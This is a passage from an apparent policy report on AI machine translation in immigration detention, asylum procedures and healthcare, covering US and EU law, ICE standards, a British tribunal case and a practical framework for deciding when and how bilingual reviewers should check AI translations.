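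The review rule therefore probably doesn't protect the Mam-speaking farmer at his medical screening in detention, where ICE's detention standards govern the use of AI translation. If staff send him to a local hospital with chest pain, the rule almost certainly applies there, because nearly all hospitals take federal health money. It may or may not apply in a county jail that holds people for ICE, depending on whether the jail's clinic receives HHS funds. The rule more clearly covers unaccompanied migrant children, because HHS, not DHS, is responsible for their shelters and funds their care.

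### Whether the rule still stands

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy* (October 2025), a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, but it left the translation rule in place. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce the provisions the court struck down but would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination.

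In July 2026, HHS also amended its separate regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a notice from LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, confirms that the amendment was limited to Title VI. The review rule therefore remains in force, and patients can complain to HHS if a provider breaks it. When HHS judges a complaint, it must give substantial weight to how important the particular communication was to the patient.

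Opponents of the rule could still argue in court that HHS had no power to impose translation duties on a hospital that never meant to discriminate. Section 1557 borrows its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, and the government now holds that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. Defenders can reply that Congress passed Section 1557 as a separate statute that requires more than Title VI does. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that plaintiffs have also used Section 1557 to bring claims about unintentional discrimination.

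### How enforcement weakened around it

Since March 2025, the federal government has withdrawn much of the wider policy that encouraged agencies and the organisations they fund to provide language help.

| Date | What changed | What stayed in force |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Executive Order 14224 made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 on access for people with limited English | Agencies may keep all their existing language services |
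| July 2025 | The Attorney General encouraged agencies to consider AI translation and English-only services | Language help that a statute, a regulation or the Constitution requires |
| December 2025 | The Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI for organisations it funds | The ban on intentional discrimination |
| July 2026 | DHS withdrew its 2011 guidance on language help for organisations it funds | Those organisations' duties under Title VI |
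| July 2026 | HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI | The ban on intentional discrimination, and the separate rules under Section 1557 |

The revoked order mattered most to federal agencies, because Title VI covers organisations that receive federal money, such as a county jail or a charity, but not the agencies themselves. ICE and USCIS had instead followed Executive Order 13166, signed by President Clinton in 2000, which told agencies to plan how people with limited English would use their services. President Trump's order revokes it but requires no agency to change its services (Federal Register, 2025). Even so, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224 "Designating English as the Official Language of the United States"* relays a report that, within two weeks, the government had cancelled a contract for translating calls to DHS about employment status and benefits.

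The Justice Department also withdrew its 2002 guidance on language help, and gives the date as 21 March 2025. The guidance covered immigration detention facilities, among other places. In it, the department asked each organisation to consider how many people needed language help, how often it met them, how important the service was and what resources it had. Unlike the healthcare rule, neither the guidance nor the order from 2000 required a qualified translator to review AI output. Their withdrawal therefore removed general pressure to provide language help, but not a specific requirement for human review.

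In July 2025, the Attorney General set out the new policy for all federal agencies in the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). The memo encourages "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" with people who have limited English. It also advises agencies to make sure translations of mission-critical information are accurate and carry a note that the English version is authoritative. That note could hurt someone who relies on a wrong date in a translated hearing notice, because the English version, which they can't read, had the right date.

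The memo leaves out human review. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* contrasts this with the government's guide to translation technology, which advises having a competent human translator check every translation. The Justice Department declined to tell Nextgov how agencies should reduce the risks. Michael Boyce, who once led a team of AI specialists at DHS, told Nextgov that agencies needed to test their tools and ask users about them, but that leaving material untranslated also carries risks.

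The Attorney General promised new guidance within 180 days, by January 2026, on exactly when agencies must still provide language help. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2026) still referred to "future" Justice Department guidance. In that notice, DHS withdrew its own 2011 guidance and reminded the organisations it funds that the law may still require them to provide language help in some circumstances. Charities and jails now have little guidance on what those circumstances are. The government's main website on the subject, lep.gov, went offline in July 2025, and the Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) promises replacements only once the new guidance exists.

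### What the end of disparate-impact liability means

In law, a practice has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone equally but harms one group more, even if nobody intended the harm. An English-only complaint form is an example. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI prohibited organisations that took federal money from using methods with this effect. The Department of Justice (2025) removed that prohibition from its own regulations in a final rule, reasoning that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination. DHS did the same in June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *DHS Trims Title VI Rules to Match New Directive* (2026). HHS followed in July.

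The Supreme Court had already ended individuals' right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Until recently, though, they could complain to the agency that funded the organisation, and the agency could investigate and put pressure on it. LeadingAge concludes that they now have effectively no recourse under Title VI. HHS will still consider unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination, but intent is much harder to prove than effect.

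Suppose a clinic gives every Somali patient unreviewed AI translations of medical instructions because they are cheap. Under the old Title VI rules, HHS could have acted because of the effect on Somali patients. Under the current Title VI rules, it would need evidence that the clinic meant to discriminate, and wanting to save money is not such evidence. HHS could still act under Section 1557 without proving intent or an unequal effect, because no qualified translator reviewed the machine translations. This makes the healthcare rule more important than it was when HHS adopted it. An organisation outside healthcare that used unreviewed AI translations would have no specific duty to have a qualified translator review them.

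The Attorney General's memo also challenges the older idea that discrimination by language amounts to discrimination by national origin. It relies on several court decisions, including two from the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court, and acknowledges in a footnote that other courts have seen a closer link. It accepts that language can be a cover for intentional discrimination but describes such cases as rare. A detainee who got a poor translation would therefore be unlikely to get federal help under Title VI without evidence that someone had singled out people of his nationality.

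### The translator's certificate in immigration cases

Someone who sends USCIS a birth certificate in Spanish must attach a full English translation. Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), the translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that he or she is competent to translate from that language into English. In immigration court, 8 CFR 1003.33 similarly requires a signed statement that the translator is competent and that the translation is true and accurate to the best of the translator's abilities. Neither regulation mentions software or requires a professional qualification, so a bilingual relative may sign the certification.

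Software can't sign such a statement, and neither can someone who pasted the document into an app but can't read the original, because that person isn't competent to translate it. The best person to sign is someone who knows both languages, has corrected the AI draft against the original and takes responsibility for the result. On this reading, the certificate already requires a bilingual person to revise AI translations. But neither regulation requires anyone to test the signer's competence, and an official who can't read the original can't tell a careful revision from raw output that someone has signed.

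The court rule applies to both sides. DHS is a party to deportation proceedings, so it must also provide a certified translation of any foreign-language document it offers as evidence. The rule doesn't cover translations that the government gives to the applicant, such as a notice translated into Spanish.

An applicant's asylum account can go uncertified because both regulations concern documents in a foreign language. An applicant who speaks into an app and copies the English into Form I-589 never submits a foreign-language document, so no translator has to certify anything. Carlos, the Brazilian man who filled in his papers by talking into a tablet, seems to have been in this position. If another person prepares the form, that person must declare that they read it back to the applicant in a language the applicant understands, but an applicant who uses an app alone has nobody to do this.

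In immigration court, a separate sworn statement supporting an application may get a check that the application form did not. If the person making the statement doesn't understand English, the courts' practice manual requires an interpreter's certificate confirming that someone read them the statement in a language they understand before they signed it.

### A ChatGPT translation before a British tribunal

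A British asylum appeal shows how an AI translation can reach a judge without the lawyers noticing. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes the case, which the First-tier Tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. The appellant, known as AA, was challenging the refusal of his protection claim. A witness, YR, had written a letter confirming that AA was a member of the Muslim Brotherhood and that the two men had taken part in political activities together in Egypt.

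The letter ended with an offer to adapt the text into a formal affidavit or make the wording more neutral. The judge recognised this as the kind of sentence a chatbot adds at the end of an answer. YR had first told the tribunal that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. When the judge asked about AI, YR said he had written it in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and then asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

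The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal had noticed the sentence before the solicitors who filed the letter did. He also criticised the absence of a formal witness statement with a statement of truth, in which the witness confirms the contents are true. But he recorded that Mr Lack, who argued against the appellant, had not asked him to give the letter less weight because of the AI translation. Mr Lack objected instead that YR had described more political involvement than AA himself had.

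*AA* therefore doesn't establish that tribunals will accept AI translations once a relative has checked them. Nobody argued the point, and decisions of the First-tier Tribunal don't bind other judges. The daughter's check was also weak as human review. She was the witness's relative, and Lee's account mentions no proof of her competence as a translator. A line-by-line comparison should have revealed an English sentence with no match in the Arabic, but she either missed it or didn't realise that it mattered.

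Solicitors can avoid the problem by asking every witness how a translation was made, keeping the original and having a qualified person compare the two before filing. The comparison matters more than searching for stray chatbot phrases, because a mistranslation usually doesn't contain any. An Upper Tribunal decision describes another appeal in which the judge noted that no translator had confirmed the accuracy of court documents about the appellant's father. A signed statement from a translator would have answered that doubt, though the judge had others about the documents.

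Judges also have growing reasons to be suspicious of AI-generated documents. Rose (2026), in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*, reports the Upper Tribunal's concern that such documents could threaten the integrity of immigration appeals. An honest witness who used ChatGPT only to translate may look like one who used it to invent evidence, and the original text is the best way to show the difference.

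The Upper Tribunal has stated that lawyers who put confidential client documents into a public chatbot such as ChatGPT place them in the public domain, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools*. In the tribunal's view, this breaches client confidentiality and gives up legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer secret. The tribunal considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot free of these risks. Mondaq expects other courts to examine the point further because it is unclear what arguments the tribunal had heard.

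### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its strictest remaining duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, one of which is helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including assessing how reliable the evidence is. This appears to cover software that translates an applicant's account for the official who will decide the case.

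Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's rights, which includes having no material influence on the decision. One ground for exemption is that the system performs only a preparatory task, and Recital 53, part of the Act's introductory text, gives AI used for "translation of initial documents" as an example. An agency or supplier could therefore argue that its translation tool only prepares the file and that the assessment happens later, when an official reads it.

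That argument is reasonable for a bus ticket or a registration form, but much weaker for an asylum account. The official assesses the translation because he or she usually can't read the original. If the software changes "I" to "we", as in the reported case of the Afghan woman, the official starts from the wrong facts and has no way of correcting them. It is hard to argue that a tool has no material influence on the outcome when it can change what an applicant appears to have said. The Act doesn't define "initial documents", and EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but don't let them override its articles. Still, the supplier first assesses whether its own system is exempt, so the broad reading may prevail in practice until a regulator or court rejects it.

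The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the supplier sets, and suppliers of general-purpose chatbots don't usually offer them for deciding asylum claims. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. This could apply to an asylum office that builds a chatbot into its case files. It is less clear whether it applies when a single officer pastes a letter into a chatbot.

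The Act's human-oversight duty is weaker than the American healthcare rule, even for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias and disregard the output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't explicitly require them to know both languages. An officer who can't read Pashto could therefore have the authority to reject a translation from it without being able to tell whether it is wrong. Regulators could interpret "necessary competence" to include knowledge of the source language, and oversight of translation seems unlikely to be effective without it.

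These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for asylum tools to 2 December 2027. The Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. An asylum office that installs a translation tool before the duties begin could therefore use it for several years without meeting them.

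### Interpreters in EU asylum procedure

The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, which applies to claims lodged from 12 June 2026, requires authorities to provide an interpreter for applicants who can't otherwise communicate properly, both when they register and lodge a claim and at the personal interview. Public funds must cover the cost. For older claims, a 2013 directive imposes a similar duty for the interview.

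Neither law mentions AI, but both seem to assume that the interpreter is a person. For example, applicants can ask for an interpreter of a particular sex, as a woman who has to describe a rape might, and that request would make no sense if the interpreter were an app. An authority that replaced the interpreter with software would have to argue that the software ensures proper communication, and it would need evidence for the language concerned. However, the duty to provide an interpreter applies to speech, so it doesn't guarantee that a qualified person will check the AI translation of a letter or a police report in the same file.

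The new regulation also requires authorities to audio-record the interview and to let applicants comment on mistranslations in the written record before the decision. A second interpreter can use the recording to check a disputed passage against the original words. Applicants can identify mistranslations only if someone tells them, in a language they understand, what the written record contains.

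## How to decide which translations need review

Outside American healthcare, the law mostly leaves organisations to decide which AI translations a person should check. They need to decide before staff start using a tool, because a nurse with a queue of patients or an officer on a night shift will tend to do whatever is quickest. An organisation can list the kinds of message it sends and receives and answer five questions about each:

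1. What would the worst plausible error cost?
2. Could someone undo the harm?
3. Would anyone notice the error in time?
4. How well does the tool handle this language, in this direction and for this kind of text?
5. Will the translation enter a record?

The worst plausible error matters more than the most common one. Most errors in discharge instructions are probably clumsy phrases, but one mistranslation told a patient to keep taking a kidney medicine that the doctor wanted stopped. It also matters whether anyone can repair the damage. A clinic can rebook a missed appointment, but an immigration agency can't undo what happens to someone after deporting him to the country he fled.

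Translation errors are much less dangerous when people notice them. If a translated notice gives the wrong opening hours, a patient who finds the clinic shut will tell the receptionist, who can correct it. But if software changes "I" to "we" in an asylum account, neither the applicant nor the officer is likely to notice. An organisation should assume that nobody would notice an error unless it can say who would and how.

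An organisation with no test results for the language, translation direction and kind of text it handles should assume the tool is weak. Records matter because errors in them last. Two years later, an officer may compare a sentence in a file with the applicant's testimony when nobody remembers that software translated the sentence.

The answers lead to one of four treatments.

| Treatment | When to choose it |
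|---|---|
| AI alone | The worst error would be an inconvenience, someone would soon notice and correct it, and nobody will rely on the text as a record |
| AI with later sampling | An error would do little harm, or harm that staff can undo, but might go unnoticed for some time |
| AI with bilingual revision before use | An error could change a decision, a treatment or someone's safety, or others will rely on the text as a record, and the tool produces usable drafts in that language |
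| Human only | The stakes are just as high, but the tool is weak or untested, or the exchange is live speech that nobody can revise in time |

If the answers point to different ways of handling a translation, the organisation should choose the strictest. Sampling is unsuitable for any translation that could cause serious harm, because the review comes too late to protect someone who has already relied on it.

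The questions are easier to answer for messages an institution sends, because staff know what those contain. Staff don't know what an incoming message contains until someone has understood it, so the institution has to plan for the most serious thing the message could plausibly contain.

### Four examples

A clinic can usually translate its opening hours with AI alone, because a mistake might cost someone a bus fare and the clinic would soon hear about it. But if the clinic will display the notice for years, it may as well pay someone to check it once, since the cost per reader is tiny.

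A discharge sheet needs bilingual revision before the patient leaves. An error could cause serious harm at home, where no clinician would notice it, and in the US the sheet will almost always meet at least one of Section 1557's conditions for review. Hospitals can reduce the work by having professionals translate the standard passages once, so that only the lines about the individual patient need revision. If the tool produces very poor drafts in the patient's language, as the one tested in Seattle did in Somali, a human should translate the sheet from scratch.

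How to translate a detainee's grievance depends on how urgent it is and whether it may be needed as evidence. A complaint about cold food and one about missing insulin can arrive on the same form, so someone must first check whether each grievance is urgent. AI can then translate the food complaint, with later sampling, as long as the original stays on file. The insulin complaint needs immediate attention from a person who speaks the detainee's language. An allegation of abuse needs bilingual revision before anyone rules on it, even if the danger has passed, because the detainee may later need it as evidence.

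A human should translate asylum declarations. An error can lead to deportation, the applicant usually can't read the English, and officials will compare the text with everything the applicant says later. The published accuracy tests also don't cover such accounts. If an agency tested a tool on real accounts translated from a particular language into English and got good results, it could switch to AI drafts with bilingual revision for that language, but it would have no good reason to drop the revision.

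### What ICE's detention standards allow

ICE has chosen a looser way to decide which translations need review. Its 2019 standards required detention facilities to give people with limited English "meaningful access" to programmes and activities. In the 2025 version, ICE kept the duty but removed the word "meaningful", and described its changes to the language passages as minor. The duty still covered all aspects of detention, including intake, discipline, conversations with staff, and medical care. Facilities could meet it through bilingual staff or through professional interpreting and translation, in person or by telephone, but AI was not among the listed options.

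The 2026 version, which ICE released in mid-June, allows facilities to use "machine learning-based translation or generative AI" for non-critical communication "or during informal interactions with detainees", according to the wording Common Dreams quotes. In *ICE Eliminates Detainee Protections to Help Private Contractor*, Hidalgo reports that ICE defines non-critical communication as having moderate importance, urgency and significance, and says ICE gives basic intake and grievances as examples. Hidalgo works for RAICES, a Texas organisation that provides legal help to immigrants.

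Homer Venters, the prison healthcare expert, told the Associated Press that the new standards could reduce language help by removing mandates for in-person and telephone services. The earlier mandate was weaker than his comment suggests, because the 2025 text said that facilities "may" provide access by the means it listed. A contractor could already have argued that other means were acceptable. The 2026 text makes clear that they are acceptable for anything non-critical.

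The ban on AI in critical procedures, which El Cronista reports, should protect detainees at a disciplinary hearing or a scheduled medical appointment, where staff know in advance that the conversation matters. It does much less for an unexpected disclosure, such as a man telling an officer in the housing unit that he wants to die. The word "or" in the clause also seems to allow AI in any informal interaction, including this one, however important it turns out to be.

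Intake has a similar problem. Under the 2025 standards, every new arrival must have a medical and mental health screening within 12 hours, and a specially trained detention officer may do it instead of a health worker. The questions cover past suicide attempts and current intentions. The new clause appears to treat asking for a name and date of birth as basic intake. An officer who uses a translation device for those questions could easily keep using it to ask about suicide. ICE could prevent this by stating that health screening is never basic intake.

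ICE said it revised the standards to streamline them and reduce the burden on detention operators. It also wanted to bring them closer to the rules the US Marshals Service uses for federal prisoners awaiting trial, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. The agency said it had considered operators' suggestions alongside operational, legal and policy requirements. One of those operators was GEO Group, a private prison company. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE published revised National Detention Standards that strip employment rights of detainees* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that GEO requested revisions weakening detainees' rights. The changes it describes concern pay and employment, so they aren't evidence that GEO asked for the AI clause.

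Part of that clause is defensible. An officer who wants to tell a detainee when the laundry comes back is unlikely to call a telephone interpreter, and without an app may just point. Some of the other revisions also help detainees. In *DHS Updated Detention Standards Fall Short While Funding Increases*, Ibrahim (2026), an adviser at the refugee organisation Global Refuge, welcomes earlier mental health evaluations and an explicit statement that language help is free to detainees. But she objects to AI translation for anything that staff consider non-critical. She also notes that facilities may now issue the detainee handbook electronically and print it only on request, which could make it harder to learn how to file a complaint.

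The clause may not apply everywhere yet. Detention operators work under at least three sets of standards, depending on when they signed their contracts, according to Chris Brundage in NPR's *The system meant to protect ICE detainees has collapsed* (2026). Brundage was deputy head of the detention ombudsman's office, which closed in May.

### Why grievances can't all be non-critical

Limited evidence supports Venters's objection that grievances often report a denial of lifesaving care. NPR describes a 2024 study in which two advocacy groups collected 485 grievances from six detention centres in California. Ninety-four of them, about a fifth, concerned medical care, including refused medicines. The groups obtained the 485 grievances from detainees, families and records requests, so the share across all grievances may differ.

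Urgent grievances don't always sound urgent. NPR interviewed a Mexican man, whom it calls D.E., who filed four medical grievances in March 2026 while ICE held him in California. In one, he greeted the medical department and said he was writing about his condition. He then described his brain tumour, headaches and epileptic episodes lasting up to four hours, and asked for a specialist in radiation and chemotherapy because his detention had interrupted his treatment. If a translation had garbled the words for the tumour, the seizures and the cancer treatment, staff might have seen little more than a complaint about headaches and a request for a doctor.

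NPR found no response to his requests on any of the four forms. It doesn't blame translation for this, and better translation won't help if nobody answers. In the California study, officials rejected 71% of grievances and decided only 8% in the detainee's favour. But a wrong translation can also mislead staff who want to help. Under the 2025 standards, staff should promptly refer medical grievances to the medical department, and they start the emergency procedure when they decide a problem is urgent. NPR reports that facilities should respond to immediate threats to health or safety within 24 hours and to other grievances within about five days. If the translation hides an emergency, staff may handle it as an ordinary grievance.

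The consequences can be fatal. Human Rights Watch's *Dying in Detention* (2026) counts 52 deaths in ICE custody between 20 January 2025 and 4 June 2026, and reports that the death rate was the highest in over a decade. Detainees and their families told NPR that failure to follow the grievance rules was a leading factor in the worst cases.

Treating all grievances alike is risky, even with a good translation tool. Suppose a group of detention centres receives 2,000 non-English grievances a month and translates them all with AI. If 4% are urgent, and the translation loses the urgency in 3% of those 80, staff will miss 2.4 emergencies a month, or about 29 a year. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody outside the system can supply real ones because, as NPR reports, neither ICE nor its contractors have to disclose how many grievances detainees file.

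In this example the software does well by most standards. It preserves the urgency of 97% of urgent messages, and staff miss an emergency in only about one grievance in 830. Managers who checked 20 grievances a month would find a missed emergency about once every three and a half years, so they could honestly report finding nothing wrong in their samples. In a language where the software lost the urgency of 20% of urgent messages, staff would miss 16 emergencies a month at the same total monthly volume of grievances.

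### Screening every message for urgency

Someone has to look at the originals to find these 2.4 cases, because the translation has removed the signs of danger that staff would look for in the English versions.

A bilingual person could skim each grievance before anyone sorts it. At a minute each, 2,000 grievances a month would take about 33 hours, shared among people who read the various languages. This is much quicker than bilingual revision because the reader looks only for danger and doesn't correct anything.

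The reader will make mistakes too. If the reader overlooks 5% of urgent messages and the facility relies on the reader alone, it will miss four emergencies a month, more than if it relied on the software alone. The facility should therefore treat a grievance as urgent if either the reader or the AI translation indicates danger. An emergency then goes unnoticed only when both fail on the same message. If their mistakes are unrelated, that happens about once every eight months. In practice it would happen somewhat more often, because a vague or badly written message can cause both to fail.

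A facility that can't find a reader could add a question to its grievance form asking whether anyone is ill, hurt, without medicine or in danger now. The question would need professional translation only once into each language, and staff can understand a tick without translating anything. If nine in ten detainees with an urgent problem ticked the box, missed emergencies would fall from 2.4 to 0.24 a month, or about three a year. People who can't read would need a recording or pictures. Some detainees would tick the box for minor problems, such as a cold dinner, but each of these would take a member of staff only a few minutes.

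Software could also screen the originals, but facilities shouldn't rely on it alone, because how urgent it rates a message can depend on the language, as in the study of crisis messages.

Screening also preserves most of the benefit of AI, because once staff have picked out the 80 urgent grievances and any allegations of abuse, software can translate most of the others within seconds. The same approach would work for other channels that mix trivial and serious messages, such as a hospital's patient portal or an aid organisation's chat line.

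### The case against reviewing everything

Requiring a qualified person to revise every AI translation could delay urgent information. Correcting a draft may take only minutes, but waiting for a linguist can take much longer. A family leaving hospital at midnight needs instructions that night, and if the reviewer starts work at nine the next morning, they could go home with a sheet they can't read.

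Some languages have almost no reviewers. In a year when ICE met none of its requests for Garifuna services, requiring review of every Garifuna message would probably have left Garifuna speakers with no translation. Where reviewers exist, their time is limited, so a Somali linguist who checks canteen menus has less time for discharge sheets. If review is too slow, staff may translate on their own phones instead, where the organisation can't check anything.

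As models improve, reviewers also have to spend longer to find each error. Revising a discharge sheet took an average of 7.1 minutes in the study by Brewster, Tse and colleagues. At that rate, reviewers spend about 12 hours for each critical error they could catch if one sheet in 100 contains one, and about 118 hours if one in 1,000 does. Spending 12 hours of a linguist's time to prevent a dangerous overdose seems reasonable, but 118 hours to prevent a delayed follow-up appointment is harder to justify, especially if patients also wait longer for their instructions.

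These arguments are convincing for menus, directions, opening hours and most everyday conversation. They are also somewhat convincing for routine medical text in Spanish, where recent tools have done about as well as professionals in several tests, though American hospitals must still follow the healthcare rule. As models improve, the arguments will apply to more kinds of text. But each organisation needs test results for its own tool and languages before it relaxes a check, since models that have improved in Spanish may not have improved in Tigrinya.

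These arguments are much weaker for asylum accounts. A few days' wait for a translator is usually short compared with the length of a case, and even 118 hours of work is worthwhile if it prevents a wrongful deportation. The shortage of reviewers is a real obstacle, but it tends to be worst in the languages that AI handles badly, so it can't be a reason to trust the output. If nobody can yet check an account in Garifuna, officials could use AI to get a rough idea of the account and arrange the next steps, but they should postpone any decision against the applicant until a qualified person has checked the translation. Postponement can mean more time locked up for a detained applicant, so the agency should start looking for a qualified reviewer as soon as it records the applicant's language.

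### Emergencies

Sometimes waiting for a human interpreter is more dangerous than using an unchecked translation. If a detainee who speaks only Pashto collapses with chest pain at two in the morning, staff should call for medical help, open a translation app and start trying to reach an interpreter at the same time. They can use the AI translation first and have an interpreter confirm what was said as soon as one is available.

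If the app's translation suggests danger, as in "my chest hurts" or "I took all the tablets", staff should act as though it is correct, because a false alarm usually does little harm. If the translation is reassuring, as in "I'm fine" or "no allergies", they should also check other evidence, such as the person's pulse, medical file or medicine packets. Short yes-or-no questions are safest, particularly if the person can also nod or point.

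If the person may need irreversible treatment, such as an injection, a clinician has to weigh the translation with everything else they know and decide whether waiting would be worse than treating the person now. Nobody should use the emergency to get a signature on a form that can wait, or later treat the exchange as evidence that the person changed their story.

Staff should save the audio or text in both languages if the tool allows it, and mark the notes as unchecked AI translation. Once an interpreter is on the line, staff should ask the important questions again, starting with any whose answers affect the next dose or decision. If the patient has already gone to hospital, staff should send the notes too, with a warning that nobody has confirmed them. A qualified person should then compare the saved exchange with the notes and correct any errors, ideally before the shift ends. HHS's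 letter to healthcare providers takes a similar approach to emergencies.

ICE's 2025 standards allow other detainees to interpret in an emergency, and El Cronista reports that the 2026 version keeps this exception. Another detainee may understand a dialect that the app can't translate, so staff could use both. But a patient may not want to mention HIV or a rape in front of someone from the same dormitory, which is another reason to ask the patient again when an interpreter is available.

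The exception should last only until staff can reach a qualified interpreter, and the organisation should record each use. A clinic that uses the exception for Pashto speakers every night has a predictable shortage and needs to arrange a telephone interpreter for the night shift.

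## How to carry out a review, and who may do it

An organisation that decides a translation needs bilingual revision has to find a reviewer who knows the subject and speaks both languages, including the variety used by the asylum seeker, detainee or patient. The reviewer also has to keep the contents confidential and have no tie to anyone who could gain from a wrong translation.

### Choosing the reviewer

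The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two standards that agencies can write into contracts with translation companies. ISO 17100 covers translation by people, and ISO 18587 covers post-editing, the industry's term for correcting a machine's draft.

ISO 17100 (ISO, 2015) requires a translator to have documented proof of a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time professional translating, or five years of such work without a degree. Anyone who revises another person's translation must meet the same requirement and also have experience of translating or revising in the subject concerned. A translator who has spent ten years only on patents would therefore not qualify to revise a discharge sheet. The translation company must keep a record of the evidence, and an agency can ask to see it.

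The standards use some words in ways that can mislead a buyer. In ISO 17100, "revision" means comparing the translation with the source, but "review" means reading the translation alone, and the reviewer has to be a specialist in the subject rather than a linguist. An agency that orders a "review" could get a doctor who reads only the English and cannot see that "we" should be "I". ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) defines full post-editing as producing a text comparable to a human translation, and light post-editing as producing one that is only comprehensible. A comprehensible translation can still be wrong, as the instruction to keep taking the kidney medicine was. Contracts should therefore ask for "bilingual revision" or "full post-editing" in those words.

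ISO is updating its post-editing standard. The draft refers to "non-human translation output", which includes output from large language models as well as older translation software. In *ISO 18587*, an article for a British association of translation companies, Crossley expected publication in October 2026, but Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), was still inviting comments on the draft until 11 November. According to Crossley, the new version still reserves the work for qualified post-editors and adds guidance on deciding whether a text is suitable for post-editing.

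A degree or certificate doesn't show that someone understands a particular dialect. In the case of the Mam speaker whose "heel" became an "ankle", the two interpreters knew different dialects of Mam. Where possible, the reviewer and the applicant should talk for a few minutes about something harmless, such as the journey to the appointment, and each should say privately whether they understood the other. If the writer of a text isn't available, the reviewer can read a page and say where the writer probably comes from.

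Bilingual employees need testing too. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for American state courts, recommends testing staff who deal with the public in another language. It reserves the checking of AI-translated court documents for professional legal translators. An organisation can test a candidate by having them revise a page of the kind they would handle and asking an experienced translator to mark the result.

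Spulak also illustrates why subject knowledge matters with one court's trial of AI translation, in which the software kept translating "court" as a place to play sports. Visitors were confused, and staff who didn't speak the language couldn't work out why. A legal translator would have spotted the mistake at once. In asylum cases, the equivalent knowledge includes the names of armed groups, local officials and villages, which a fluent speaker from another region may never have heard.

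Conflicts of interest are more dangerous in asylum work than in most translation. A reviewer from the applicant's country may support the party or militia that the applicant fled, or have relatives at home whom officials could threaten. Embassy staff are unsuitable for the same reasons. In detention, a Spanish-speaking officer can pass on routine information, such as when the laundry comes back, but shouldn't revise a detainee's complaint about another officer. The organisation should ask reviewers about such links before giving them the file. It should also tell the applicant roughly where the reviewer comes from and accept an objection without demanding reasons, because giving them may itself be risky. In a small community, the reviewer may know the applicant's family, so it is often better to use someone working remotely from another city.

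Confidentiality also applies to the tools a reviewer uses. Spulak warns that free translation services may use what people enter to train their software, so a reviewer who pastes in a sentence to check one word could disclose part of an asylum account. *AI Translations in Community Advocacy* (2026), a guide from the Asian American civil rights group Advancing Justice – AAJC, advises community organisations to keep client intake forms and anything that identifies a person out of AI tools. An agency that wants AI drafts of such documents needs a closed system and a signed confidentiality agreement with each outside reviewer.

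### When nobody has the credentials

The ISO requirements may exclude everyone available for Mam, Rohingya or Garifuna, because few universities teach translation in these languages and hardly anyone can make a full-time living from it for five years. Other authorities are less strict. California Courts advise hiring a translator with American Translators Association certification and a court or legal specialisation, or one from an approved company, but a court may also accept someone based on experience, education and references. Advancing Justice – AAJC prefers certified human translators, but considers an AI draft checked by people who know the language and culture "a good compromise" where full human translation costs too much.

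If an organisation can't find one person with all the skills, it can split the work between two. For example, one might be a native Rohingya speaker with everyday English and the other an asylum lawyer who writes English well. The Rohingya speaker explains each sentence of the source aloud. They have to do this without looking at the AI draft, because the lawyer would learn very little if they just read the draft and agreed with it. The lawyer then compares the explanation with the draft and asks about every difference.

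Written translation from Mam can also be relayed through Spanish, but errors accumulate. If each step preserved 95% of the details, about 90% would remain after both. Spanish also lacks some distinctions that Mam makes. Mayan languages generally have separate words for older and younger siblings, while the Spanish "hermano" covers both older and younger brothers, so the English translator can't tell which brother died unless the Mam speaker adds a note. The organisation should keep the Spanish text so that errors can be traced to the right step. AI is strong at translating Spanish into English, so it can reasonably draft that step, leaving the Mam speaker, who is harder to find, to work on the Mam.

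In the longer term, an agency can train bilingual people from the community. They need a language test, practice with the vocabulary of the clinic or the asylum office, and clear rules on confidentiality. They also need to learn to write "I don't know this word" instead of guessing, which may be hard if they think they will lose the job for it. An experienced translator of another language can teach the method without knowing Rohingya. Training takes at least weeks, so the agency has to begin before an urgent file arrives, and it should pay people for the work. Whichever arrangement it uses, the agency should record it plainly in the file, for example "checked by two people, neither a certified translator".

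### The review, step by step

The reviewer needs the original as the person made it, such as the handwritten letter or the audio. A retyped copy or an automatic transcript may already contain mistakes, and a translation can match a faulty transcript perfectly. The work then goes in this order:

1. Confirm the language and the variety. A file marked "Farsi" may be in Dari, and one marked "Spanish" may come from a Mam speaker with little Spanish. A reviewer who doesn't know the variety well should pass the file on.
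2. Read the whole source before opening the AI draft, noting who the people are, what happened when, and anything unclear. Someone who reads a fluent draft first can easily find its meaning in the original.
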